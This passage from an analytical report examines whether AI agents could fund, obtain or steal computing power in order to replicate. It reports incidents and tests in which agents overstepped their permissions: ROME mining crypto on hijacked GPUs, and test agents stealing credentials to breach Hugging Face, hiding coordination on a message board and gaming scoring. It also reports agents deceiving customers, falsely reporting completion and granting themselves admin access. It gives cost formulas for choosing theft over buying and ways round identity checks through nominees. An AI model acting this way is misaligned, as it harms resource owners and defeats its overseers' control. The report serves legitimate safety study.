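These figures assume that the agent succeeds equally often on cheap and expensive projects, but the 2025 results show otherwise. Mazeika and colleagues credited each agent with the professional's price for every project it completed. No client paid, but the totals show which kinds of project the agents could do. The number of projects and the last two columns below are calculated from their figures.

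| Agent (October 2025) | Projects completed | Share of projects | Money credited | Share of money | Average per completed project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 6 | 2.5% | $1,720 | 1.2% | $287 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 2.1% | $1,280 | 0.9% | $256 |
| Grok 4 | 5 | 2.1% | $858 | 0.6% | $172 |
| GPT-5 | 4 | 1.7% | $1,180 | 0.8% | $295 |
| ChatGPT agent | 3 | 1.3% | $520 | 0.4% | $173 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 0.8% | $210 | 0.1% | $105 |

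Each agent earned a share of the available money that was less than half the share of projects it completed. The median project was worth $200, but a few large ones, some above $10,000, raised the average to $600. The projects Manus completed were worth $287 on average, but it completed so few that its expected revenue was about $7 per attempt, compared with a spending limit of $30.

If Fable 5's successes were also worth $287 on average, its expected revenue per attempt would be $45 instead of $96. Fable 5.2's would fall from $248 to $119, too little to cover a cost of $150. Whether the best current model could cover its costs with these projects therefore depends on which ones it completes, and six successes by an older agent are weak evidence about that. The bias towards cheap projects may also have weakened, because in the July 2026 results agents did at least as well on projects that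 had taken professionals longer, and longer projects generally cost more.

### What a benchmark leaves out

An agent in the benchmark can fail 84 projects out of 100 and still move on to the next, but a freelancer with that record would soon run out of clients. The professionals whom Mazeika and colleagues recruited had completed 89 earlier jobs on average, and clients could see that history. A new agent has no history, and if bad reviews or a ban force it to open another account, it has to pay K again. If a nominee charges $50 and an account lasts five attempts, that adds $10 to the cost of each attempt.

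The benchmark also values the work at what people charged for it. If many agents can do a job, they will compete for it, and the price will fall towards the cost of the cheapest one. Mazeika and colleagues track a version of this, which they call "autoflation", by measuring how much the cost of the whole set of projects falls when a buyer uses an AI wherever one can do the work for less. Falling prices are bad for an agent that needs a surplus. A rogue agent is in an especially weak position because it has to pay for nominees and concealment while competing with legitimate agents that don't.

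However, a real agent can choose its jobs, whereas the benchmark makes every agent attempt all of them, including work it has almost no chance of completing. An agent that succeeded 60% of the time on a fifth of the projects and 5% of the time on the rest would have an overall success rate of 16%, the same as Fable 5's. If it took only the first kind, at $287 each, it would earn an average of $172 per attempt, enough to cover even the $150 limit. The 2025 successes did cluster in a few areas, such as audio editing, logos and advertisements, report writing, and interactive charts.

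To specialise, though, an agent must know what it's good at, and current agents are poor at judging this. The Center for AI Safety found that they tend to be too optimistic about their own work. It also built an AI judge to replace the human evaluators and adjusted it to match human verdicts on older models. The judge then passed far too many of the newer models' projects: 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, when people accepted 6.25%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, when people accepted 8.33%. Job length doesn't predict failure either. An agent could still learn from experience which jobs are profitable, but it would have to pay for its failures while it learned.

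The judge's mistakes suggest that an agent willing to deceive clients could earn more than its automation rate implies, at least until they complained. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator, while its 3D model was crude and unfinished. Someone had to open the 3D model to notice, so a client who was in a hurry or used AI to check the work might have paid.

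Qu and colleagues worry about a more serious form of this. An agent that adjusts its behaviour to increase revenue may find that spam or phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords or money) pays better than honest work, even if its developer never intended that. Income counts towards the break-even condition whether it is legal or illegal.

Finally, the benchmark covers only part of the market. It excludes work that involves talking to the client, which would probably be harder for an agent. It also excludes back-end programming, the code users don't see in a website or app, because evaluators couldn't easily check it in a browser. Programming is one of the things agents do best, and Qu and colleagues expect them to compete hardest with freelancers there, so the automation rate may understate what an agent could earn as a programmer.

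### Agents that hold their own money

Some developers have already tried to build agents that support themselves. In February 2026 Conway Research released Automaton, an agent that has its own cryptocurrency wallet and stops when the balance reaches zero. It buys servers and the use of AI models from the company's service, Conway Cloud. It pays in stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold the value of a currency such as the dollar. The payments go through x402, a protocol that lets software pay for online services.

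Conway Research promised that its agent, the Automaton, would earn its own living, improve itself and copy itself without human help. The design makes it believable that an Automaton can spend money on its own, but gives little evidence that it can earn its living, because whoever launches it can also fund its wallet.

Survival isn't good evidence of earnings either. An agent that starts with B dollars, spends C a day and earns a smaller amount R a day lasts B/(C − R) days. With $100 and costs of $5 a day, it lasts 20 days with no income and 100 days if it earns $4 a day, but it relies on its starting money in both cases. An Automaton's accounts could show that it pays its own way only if they separated customers' payments from its owner's deposits. Two months after the launch, Qu and colleagues still saw only limited evidence that agents could support themselves for long in realistic conditions.

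Stopping an Automaton when its balance reaches zero works as a safety measure mainly because the supplier won't serve a customer who can't pay. It doesn't stop an agent that earns well. Reliance on Conway Cloud is a stronger limit because it puts an Automaton at Level 2 whatever its balance. If the company closes the account, the agent has to find another host.

Other agents have acquired money. Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a social-media account and a cryptocurrency wallet, became a "crypto millionaire", according to a 2025 BBC headline cited by Qu and colleagues. But they write that most agents of this type depend on a single source of income, typically *meme coins*, tokens whose value comes mainly from their popularity online. A popular token can pay for many servers, but other agents can't count on repeating that windfall.

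### Running a business

Tests of whole businesses come closer to the break-even condition than freelance projects do, because the agent has to manage money over a long period. The company Andon Labs built one such test, Vending-Bench, in 2025. The agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine, which involves finding suppliers, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. In the first results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average, more than a human who tried the same task. But its performance varied widely, and in some runs it misunderstood a delivery and never recovered. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 in a later version that lasts a simulated year, partly by dishonest means such as promising a customer a refund and not sending it.

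Making a profit from real customers was harder. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It lost money over the first month, selling some items below cost and letting employees talk it into discounts. A second phase later that year, with newer models and better tools, mostly ended the losses. The shop was still an easy case, since people restocked the shelves and the agent never had to hide who was running it.

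These results support a narrower claim than full self-sufficiency, which Qu and colleagues make in reply to the objection that earning a living is too hard for an agent. They point out that an agent needn't be profitable at everything, or all the time. One good niche may be enough. An agent that can't cover its costs this month could also shut down most of its activity, pay only for storage, and start again when models become cheaper. It would need a way to restart, such as a small program on a cheap server, and a host that keeps its files in the meantime.

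## What have tests shown about agents obtaining resources?

To turn money into a running server, an agent must choose a supplier, open an account, pay, and install itself on the rented machine. Researchers have tested these steps since 2023, usually one at a time. By 2025, models were good at shopping but failed when a supplier asked them to prove their identity.

### Early tests

In 2023 the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, now a separate organisation called METR, built four simple agents, three on versions of GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*). The team wanted to know how close the agents were to *autonomous replication and adaptation*, which means making money, using it to get computing power, installing themselves on new machines, and switching strategies when one fails.

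Each agent attempted 12 tasks. One of the easiest was to find a password in a set of files. Harder ones included setting up a language model on a rented Amazon server and obtaining a student's university password by sending a fake email. The student had agreed to take part, and the researchers intercepted the emails. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. They often made sensible plans but got stuck on ordinary obstacles. One agent that needed web hosting gave up at one company's security check, then kept clicking the wrong part of another company's page.

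The agents often failed to create online accounts, so the researchers gave them working accounts for most tasks. An agent that had to set up the Amazon server started with an Amazon account. The task tested whether the agent could use the server but skipped the sign-up step, where Amazon could have rejected it.

### RepliBench

In 2025 Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, published a much larger test called *RepliBench*. They designed it with a version of *fault tree analysis*, a method engineers use to work backwards from an event to whatever could bring it about. They started from an AI that copies itself across the internet, identified four broad abilities it would need, and divided these into 20 families of related tasks, with 86 tasks in total. They tested five models. (The AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* blog post also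 mentions 65 tasks and seven models, but the paper's abstract gives 86 and five.)

The table shows the four domains. The last column is a judgement about which route each domain mostly tests.

| Domain | What the agent has to do | Example task | Main route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining model weights | Copy the files that define it out of a controlled environment | Move model files to another server despite security measures of varying strength | Take |
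| Obtaining resources | Get money or computing power for new copies | Sign up for an Amazon cloud account, with simulated email and text-message verification | Buy |
| Replicating onto compute | Start a working copy on a new machine | Install copies across a network, then see whether a copy can do the same | Make |
| Persistence | Keep its access to those machines and avoid coming back under human control | Build a system for directing a network of machines, following a fixed specification | Make |

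Black and colleagues scored the models by *pass@10*, the probability that at least one of ten attempts at a task succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, independently of the others, then

pass@10 = 1 − (1 − s)^10.

A pass@10 of 50% means that an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, an agent can reach that score by succeeding on only about 6.7% of them, or roughly 1 in 15.

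Given ten attempts at each task, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 of the 20 when tested on the hardest version of each. Whether ten attempts is a fair allowance depends on the task. An agent can run a faulty installation program ten times on its own machine without anybody noticing, but a bank may close an application after two failed identity checks and keep a record of both.

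Buying computing power was one of the models' strengths. They could navigate cloud companies' websites, rent a suitably sized server, and handle cryptocurrency payments. They also had some success persuading simulated people to give them money, which counts as taking rather than buying if the agent lies. But every model failed a simple simulated know-your-customer check. The Institute concluded that models would face significant barriers to using the traditional financial system "without human enablers".

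That qualification matters because the task tested whether the model could pass with an invented identity, not whether it could find and pay a nominee with a real one. K, the cost of getting past a check, may therefore have been very high for an agent working alone but quite low for one with a willing accomplice. Once the nominee had opened the account, the agent could have gone back to renting servers, which it did well.

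### Newer results

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, tracks 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. These figures are average success rates over ten repeats, a much stricter measure than pass@10. A model that succeeds at a task in 60% of attempts has a pass@10 above 99.9% on that task.

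On simplified tasks in the third quarter of 2025, the five leading models were still best at getting computing power and money, and weaker at installing copies of themselves and keeping access to the machines.

The combined success rate doesn't show whether identity checks became easier for models. In its original post, the Institute expected scores on that task to rise substantially with the next models, because image generation had improved since the test. *Updates on AISI's work*, which lists the AI Security Institute's posts up to 26 October 2026, has no title announcing a new RepliBench result. The models' complete failure on the task in 2025 is therefore weak evidence about today's models, which are several generations newer.

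*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that several models broke into vulnerable servers and installed working copies of themselves, which then did the same to new targets. Because the models took over the servers instead of renting them, no supplier had a chance to ask for identification.

### What a failure shows

RepliBench is meant to provide evidence that a model can't replicate. If replication requires every ability it tests and a model lacks some of them, the model probably can't replicate. A developer can use such a result in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. RepliBench can't prove that an agent is able to replicate, and the Institute doesn't claim otherwise.

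The argument holds only if the models failed because they lacked the ability, and some failures had other causes. Some models took no action but reported that they had finished the task. Others noticed that they were in a simulation and refused to continue, or skipped parts that seemed unethical. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a case study by the Institute, reviewed 6,390 transcripts from other tests and found similar problems. These included refusals and faults in the use of tools, either of which can make a capable model look incapable.

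A test can also stop an agent too early. Evaluators usually limit how much computing power an agent may use on a task, and the AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* explains that raising the limit changes which tasks agents can solve. A model that fails a task in a test with a low limit might therefore complete it when given more computing power.

The argument also needs each step to be necessary. An agent needs computing power to replicate, but it can either buy it or take it. In a fault tree, these two routes would be joined by "or", meaning either is enough, rather than by "and", meaning both are required. Failing an identity check rules out only the purchases that require one, so it would show that the agent can't get a server only if every other route were also closed. The 2026 experiment shows that some models can take computing power when the target is poorly defended.

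An agent also doesn't always need to steal its own model's files. If it runs on an open-weight model, it can download them legally. In a 2026 comparison on the Institute's list of posts, recent open models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Kinniment and colleagues left theft of the files out of their definition because somebody else might already have leaked or stolen them.

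### What a pass shows

Suppose an agent can do each step some of the time. Its chance of completing the whole chain depends on what happens when a step fails. If an attempt succeeds with probability s, and each failure gets the agent shut down with probability d, the agent keeps trying until it either succeeds or is caught. Its chance of getting through one step is

s / (s + (1 − s)d).

An agent that must complete four steps, with a 60% chance of success on each attempt, has a 13% chance of finishing if every failure exposes it. The chance rises to 32% if half of its failures expose it and to 77% if only a tenth do, even though the agent is equally skilled in all three cases. This simple model assumes that attempts are independent and that the agent can retry as often as it needs to, but it shows why scores on separate steps can't be converted into a probability of replication without knowing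 how closely suppliers and overseers are watching. Tests with a simulated supplier provide little evidence about that.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rate the evidence for autonomous replication as "speculative". They reviewed two studies of it, which covered systems available up to mid-2025 and had opposing results. None of the 19 studies in their wider review did well on *external validity*, which is how far results apply to real conditions. They add that researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous abilities realistically, because a fully realistic test of whether an AI can escape would risk letting it escape.

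Their rating doesn't take account of the 2026 experiment, which demonstrated the complete chain of steps. This weakens the objection that the full process can only be inferred from tests of its parts. But the servers were vulnerable, and the result doesn't show how often models would succeed against well-defended machines, or how long their copies would last once somebody started looking for them.

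### Whether an agent would try

All these tests measure *capability*, which is what an agent can do when it tries, rather than *propensity*, which is how likely it is to try. The two can differ greatly. For example, an agent that tries to take a server in only one run out of 100,000, and succeeds in 60% of its attempts, will take about six servers in a million runs.

Kinniment and colleagues deliberately kept agents' willingness to do a task from affecting their test. When an agent replied that it couldn't complete a task, a researcher replaced the refusal with a statement that it would make a plan, and let it continue. They did this ten times in one run of the fake-email task, or for about 6% of the agent's actions. This was sensible for measuring ability, since a criminal might retrain a model not to refuse. But the results can't show what the agent would have done without this intervention.

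According to the AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, a perfect score on RepliBench wouldn't mean that a model would try to replicate spontaneously. In December 2025, the Institute had no evidence of models doing so. Dunton (2026) reported in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* that agents have since acted without permission in other ways, for example by creating fake online identities to pressure a software maintainer.

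In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) directly measured models' propensity to choose harmful tools. They gave models a task and two simulated tools for completing it, one safe and one harmful. They told the model that both tools would achieve the same result and warned it about the consequences of using the harmful one. The tools were equally easy to use, so the choice depended less on skill. The researchers then added pressure, such as a deadline, a shortage of resources or a financial incentive. The full benchmark has 5,874 combinations of scenario and pressure across four areas, including cybersecurity and self-replication.

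Under pressure, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the harmful tool in 79% of cases. OpenAI's o4-mini chose harmful tools 15.8% of the time when their names sounded harmful and 59.3% of the time when the names sounded innocent, although the descriptions and warnings were the same. Some models seem to have reacted more to alarming words than to the harm itself.

The safe tool returned a technical error every time the model used it correctly, so the test measured what models do when the permitted route is blocked. This makes the results especially relevant to checks on purchases, since an agent that a cloud company has just turned away is in much the same position. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the models were given a harmful tool that was ready to use, whereas a real agent would have to find or invent its own way around the refusal. The test also used models from 2025.

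### A test of route choice

RepliBench mostly tells agents how to obtain a resource. Telling an agent to sign up for a cloud account tests whether it can buy computing power, but not whether it would buy it if it could use somebody else's machine instead. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes cybersecurity tests in which all five models sometimes used workarounds or prohibited actions instead of the intended solution. These tests show that models sometimes switch methods on their own, but not how their choice depends on the money and effort each method takes.

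A better test would let the agent make, buy or take what it needs, and vary how much money, time or tokens each option requires. Suppose an agent has to analyse a large set of images by a deadline, and its own machine is too slow. It could write a more efficient program, which would use some of its limited token budget. It could buy time on a simulated cloud server at a price p, after an identity check that adds K in money or delay. Or it could take time on another team's simulated server, which its password opens but its instructions don't permit it to use. It could also stop, or ask its user for help.

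Researchers would first assign the agent each route in turn, to confirm that it can complete all three. Otherwise they couldn't tell whether an agent that never takes anything is honest or just doesn't know how. They would then let the agent choose a route, and repeat the test many times while changing one thing at a time, such as p, K, the chance that the other team notices, or whether the instructions explicitly forbid using that team's server.

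Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) offer a suitable method in *Propensity Inference*. They varied 12 features of a model's surroundings, six strategic and six not, and estimated statistically how much each one affected unsanctioned behaviour. The AI Security Institute's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* acknowledges the criticism that researchers find bad behaviour by deliberately searching for it, and this method helps address that. How often an agent steals in a scenario built to tempt it reveals little about how often agents steal in general, so it is more informative to change only the identity check and measure how the agent's behaviour changes.

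The results might look like this, with invented numbers for 100 runs in each condition.

| What the agent does | Weak identity check | Strict identity check | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys | 70 | 30 | −40 |
| Makes | 20 | 40 | +20 |
| Takes | 5 | 15 | +10 |
| Stops or asks its user | 5 | 15 | +10 |

Economists call the share of lost customers who move to a particular alternative a *diversion ratio*. In this example, the strict check stops 40 purchases. Half of those agents make the resource instead, a quarter take it, and a quarter stop or ask. The cloud company's sales would fall by the same amount if all 40 agents had given up, so its records couldn't show whether the check had contained them. About 100 runs per condition would be enough to detect a change as large as the rise in taking from 5% to 15%, but smaller changes would need more.

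The coding tests suggested that spending its user's money may have little effect on an agent's choices, so researchers should vary delays and token budgets as well as dollar prices. They should also vary the names and order of the options, because names strongly affected o4-mini's choices.

A harder problem, which the AI Security Institute warns about, is that models may notice they are being evaluated and change their behaviour. The Institute has built a tool that simulates realistic workplaces to make this less likely, but hiding a test is difficult. Its list of posts describes an agent called OpenClaw that worked out, from inside an isolated test environment, which organisation was running it. Recognising the test could bias results in either direction, since an agent might avoid taking anything in order to look trustworthy, or take more freely because it thinks nobody will be harmed.

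Even a realistic test would provide better evidence about an agent that exceeds its user's instructions than about a rogue agent. Researchers can put an ordinary commercial model under a deadline and see whether it oversteps. To study a rogue agent, they would have to instruct or train a model to value its own survival, and its willingness to steal would then depend partly on how they did that.

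## Why buy what can be taken?

An agent that can use somebody else's computer for free may have little reason to rent one. But taking also has drawbacks, which belong in the same comparison as the drawbacks of buying.

Let A be the cost of getting access to a resource, and let g be the chance, for each unit taken, that the owner notices and acts. L is still what the agent loses if somebody catches it. Taking q units costs about A + qgL and buying them costs K + q(p + rL), so taking is cheaper when

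A + qgL < K + q(p + rL).

Three things make the left-hand side small. A is zero if the agent already has the password or runs on the machine it wants to misuse, g is low if the owner watches poorly, and L is low if the agent has little to lose.

With the earlier numbers (K of $300, p of $5, r of one in a thousand and L of $1,000), buying 100 units costs $900. An agent that already has access and faces a g of 2 in 1,000 can take them for an expected cost of $200. If better monitoring raises g to 20 in 1,000, taking 100 units costs $2,000, and taking is cheaper only for up to 21 units, because avoiding the identity check is still worth the risk for small amounts. But monitoring deters only an agent with something to lose. If L falls to $100, taking 100 units costs $200 even with the better monitoring, while buying them costs $810.

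The formula treats theft as another expense. A well-trained agent might refuse to steal however much cheaper it is than buying, so the formula describes only agents that lack this scruple or can override it.

Checks on purchases don't cover resources the organisation running the AI already has. A company that trains models has passed its suppliers' checks and paid for its machines. If one of its agents misuses those machines, no supplier sees a new customer or a new payment. Because firms allocate resources internally by instruction, as Coase observed, the misuse may not produce a bill either. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that agents inside leading AI companies could plausibly start small unauthorised deployments, but couldn't make them highly robust.

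### ROME

A programming agent called ROME seems to have taken computing power from its own developers, a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba. The team describes the incident in *Let It Flow* (2025), its paper on building the agent. ROME has 30 billion parameters, according to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say*. The team was training it with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. Each attempt ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the agent can reach.

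An AI agent diverted GPUs, the chips that train AI models, from training to mining cryptocurrency, in which computers perform calculations in return for new coins. It also opened a hidden connection to an outside computer. Alibaba Cloud's firewall had reported a burst of security violations from the training servers, including traffic that looked like mining. The team first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside intruder, but the violations recurred across several runs, and their times matched episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code.

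The developers owned and paid for the computing power that the agent took. A cloud company's firewall raised the alarm by monitoring network traffic. An identity check on the account would have found only a genuine research team.

There is much less evidence about motive. The agent mined without being prompted to, and its tasks didn't require it. The team calls the behaviour one of several "instrumental side effects" of training, which leaves the motive unclear, because an instrumental action serves some further goal and a side effect doesn't. The paper doesn't identify a goal or report how much the agent mined.

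Mining would make some sense for an agent seeking income. Renting GPUs usually costs more than the mined coins are worth, so mining is profitable mainly when somebody else pays for the hardware. C_cloud would then be zero in Qu and colleagues' break-even condition, and a small revenue could be enough. But mining on hijacked machines is a common crime that people have described at length online, so the agent may have been reproducing a familiar pattern rather than seeking income.

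It isn't certain that ROME did the mining. *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue*, a LessWrong discussion, notes that the paper covers the incident under training data rather than the training process. The team had other models produce example runs for ROME to learn from, and one of those models may have done the mining. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that the researchers tightened the model's restrictions and changed its training. Neither the researchers nor Alibaba immediately answered Axios' request for comment.

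### The attack on Hugging Face

The records are much better for July 2026, when agents OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. An agent proves success by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in supposedly isolated environments, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability.

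Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 transcripts over six days at OpenAI. Two work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released to the public.

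Many of the agents had tasks that were probably unsolvable. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

The agents took resources from at least four owners:

- **OpenAI:** They turned an internal server for software packages into their message board, and later gained control of other research computers.
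- **A customer of Modal, a cloud company:** They took over a computing environment that the customer was renting, which gave them easier access to the internet.
- **A user of an unnamed storage company:** They kept files in this person's account.
- **Hugging Face:** They obtained users' credentials, private datasets and four private code repositories, and ran their own commands on its production systems.

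The agents took an environment that a customer had legitimately rented from Modal, and they never breached Modal's own platform. Because the rental was legitimate, even a perfect identity check by Modal would have approved the account.

Stolen accounts can also take the place of a nominee. One agent wanted access to a restricted dataset and chose which stolen Hugging Face credential to use for the request. It picked an account that looked more established and so seemed more likely to be approved. The account's owner hadn't agreed to help, wasn't paid, and couldn't blackmail the agent without first discovering what it was doing.

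Hugging Face noticed the attack first. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an AI-assisted system for sorting security alerts connected several signals. The company cut off the agents' access on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July, when it still did not know whose agents they were. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity on its research systems. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack.

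Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed earlier chances to step in. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the package server as a message board, but advised that the run didn't need to stop. After the server failed on 4 July, OpenAI took it offline, fixed the flaw it had found, and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. OpenAI's monitoring worked at least partly, but g stayed low because the people who saw the alerts didn't grasp how serious they were.

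### What the agents wanted

The agents apparently aimed mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scoring program, 89 in solutions or records of other attempts, and 66 in shared infrastructure or credentials more broadly. An agent could have several motives, but the primary one was information about the scoring for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The attack wasn't an attempt at economic independence, and none of the seven motives on the list was earning money or surviving after the test.

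The exact percentages are uncertain because GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, did the classifying, and Wijk and colleagues had no time to check its work closely. OpenAI's report puts more emphasis on the search for solutions, but both accounts describe agents trying to pass a test.

The agents didn't need the information. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce the correct flags. They hesitated to submit them because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by cheating. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags straight away. Their behavior doesn't look like the careful comparison of costs that the formula assumes.

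The formula does help explain why so little deterred them. An agent with an impossible task already expects to fail, and an agent near the end of its budget will soon stop anyway, so L is close to zero for both and the threat of a shutdown means little to them. Other agents recruited such agents for risky experiments that could ruin the recruits' runs. One agent with a large remaining budget hesitated, then reasoned that it might also have little to lose: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

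OpenAI found that some agents had also been rewarded during training for using access they weren't supposed to have. In one practice task, an agent had to set the time on a social media post, but the website had no option for this. The agent gave itself administrator access, changed the time and got the reward. This kind of probing became more common over the course of a training run that contributed to the internal research model.

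The agents' choice of methods depended on more than price. One agent found that it could email a dataset's owner from a hijacked system and politely ask for access. It asked for consent on the message board, where another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people). The first agent dropped the plan, even though the email would have cost almost nothing, and the agents continued to break into servers.

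### What one stolen credential can supply

A theft by humans shows how much an AI agent could gain from a single stolen credential. In March 2026, thieves stole an API key from METR and used it for three weeks to run AI models. METR (2026) disclosed the theft in August and valued the use at about $600,000. METR didn't lose that much, because the model developer had provided the credits for free, so Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* describes the figure as the credits' commercial value.

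An agent that completed every project in the Remote Labor Index would have earned less than a quarter of the $600,000 that the stolen key supplied. At a dollar an hour, the rate Qu and colleagues cite for a cheap model, that sum would pay for almost 1,200 agents running continuously for three weeks.

Stolen credits are less useful than the same amount of cash. They pay only for the models the key unlocks, so an agent would still need a machine for its tools and files. The developer can also cancel the key at any time.

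METR took so long to notice partly because it often uses models heavily. Wijk and colleagues estimate that their own investigation consumed about $400,000 of free credits in six days, or $67,000 a day, while the thieves averaged about $29,000. METR was also used to seeing strange error messages during large evaluations, and it had no way to put a spending limit on the key. Since the credits were free, there was no bill to alert anyone.

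Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026) reports that somebody used a key stolen from a small software company in Mexico to run up more than $82,000 of charges in roughly two days. The company normally spent about $180 a month. This thief spent faster than METR's thief but got much less in total. A thief can take the most from an owner who uses a lot and doesn't pay by the unit, and an AI company's research department may fit that description well.

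### Does taking scale?

One objection to taking is that it can't support an agent for long, because victims notice. If taking each unit has a probability g of being discovered, an agent can expect to take about 1/g units before the owner stops it. That is 500 units if g is 2 in 1,000, and 50 if g is 20 in 1,000. g probably also rises with the amount taken, since an owner is more likely to notice losing half of its computing power than losing 1%. An agent that pays can keep buying more, and suppliers will usually welcome the business.

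The cases so far give some support to this objection.

| What was taken | Owner | How long it lasted | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model use | Mexican software company | About 2 days | Charges about 455 times the normal monthly cost |
| Access to production systems | Hugging Face | About 3 days | AI-assisted analysis of security alerts |
| Model use | METR | 3 weeks | Heavy use that matched no evaluation |
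| Internal package server | OpenAI | About 10 weeks, with interruptions | A network scan, an outage, then unusual account activity |
| GPUs for training | ROME's developers | Not reported | Firewall alerts |

The longest theft with a known duration took place inside the organisation running the agents, but five cases are too few to establish a pattern. The table also can't include thefts that nobody has noticed, so it probably makes theft look easier to detect than it is.

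Agents can also share the work of getting in. At Hugging Face, one agent found working credentials and later a way into the company's systems. It posted the credentials on the message board, and once another agent had posted the method too, hundreds of agents joined in, each with an A close to zero. A group of agents could also take a little from many owners instead of a lot from one, which would keep g low for each theft.

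But agents that get in the same way can also lose access at the same time. When Hugging Face replaced its credentials, every agent relying on them was locked out. In Qu and colleagues' race between copying and removal, discovering a shared point of entry raises λ_takedown for many copies at once. An agent that rents servers through separate accounts is less likely to lose them all on the same day.

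Theft therefore seems better suited to short projects than to keeping an agent running for years. But a short theft might still fund a long period of buying. For example, an agent that ran on stolen computing power for three weeks could save whatever it earned and rent servers afterwards.

### When buying isn't an option

Another objection is that the agents in both incidents had little opportunity to buy. They worked in restricted environments, and neither account mentions money they could spend. They mostly had to choose between taking something and failing the task, so the incidents don't show that agents prefer taking to buying.

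On 10 July, some of OpenAI's agents tried to open Hugging Face accounts and requested access to private datasets. A few requests succeeded, but others went unanswered, and the website sometimes rejected the agents as bots. OpenAI hasn't observed any successful attempt to open an account. The break-in began early the next morning, but the agents had been sharing stolen credentials since the morning of 10 July, so it isn't clear that they turned to theft because they were refused access.

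The agents could also have stopped and reported that their tasks were impossible. Wijk and colleagues searched all the transcripts for agents that thought of alerting a human to the hacking or cheating. They found between three and six, none of which alerted a human.

Different instructions might have prevented much of this. After the attack, OpenAI tested how often a model would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products. An ordinary commercial agent would therefore probably take what it needs less often than the July incident suggests.

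This is less reassuring about a rogue agent, which could ignore such instructions. Like the agents in these tests, it might also have no money and no account in its own name. If it had money and someone willing to hold an account for it, it might prefer to rent a server quietly rather than risk a break-in. Neither incident can show which it would choose, but a controlled test that left every option open could.

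## What can cloud and model providers see and stop?

An agent with money can pay to use an AI model in two ways. It can rent machines with AI chips from a cloud company and run its own copy of a model on them, or it can pay a model provider, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, for each answer and run only a small controlling program itself. A cloud company knows how many machines a customer uses and for how long, but usually doesn't look at what runs on them, while a model provider receives everything the agent asks the model.

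### Agents that rent their thinking

OpenClaw, an open-source agent program that became popular in early 2026, works the second way. A few text files, about 50 kilobytes in total, describe an agent's personality and goals and distinguish it from other OpenClaw agents. The rest of the agent is public software and a paid connection to a model.

To copy itself, such an agent rents a server (perhaps through its user's account), installs the public software, uploads its text files and starts the program. The model runs elsewhere, so a cheap server is enough, and some hosts offer small ones free. Uploading the text files at 10 megabits a second takes about 0.04 seconds. Sending a model with 500 billion parameters (the numbers set during training) at that speed would take more than nine days, because it fills about a terabyte at two bytes per parameter. AI companies also guard the files of their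 leading models, while an agent can usually read its own text files.

But the copies can't work without the provider's model. If they share an account and the provider closes it, they all stop at once. The provider could also look for copies by searching across its accounts for instructions that are nearly the same. A model doesn't normally retain earlier requests, so each copy has to send its instructions again every time.

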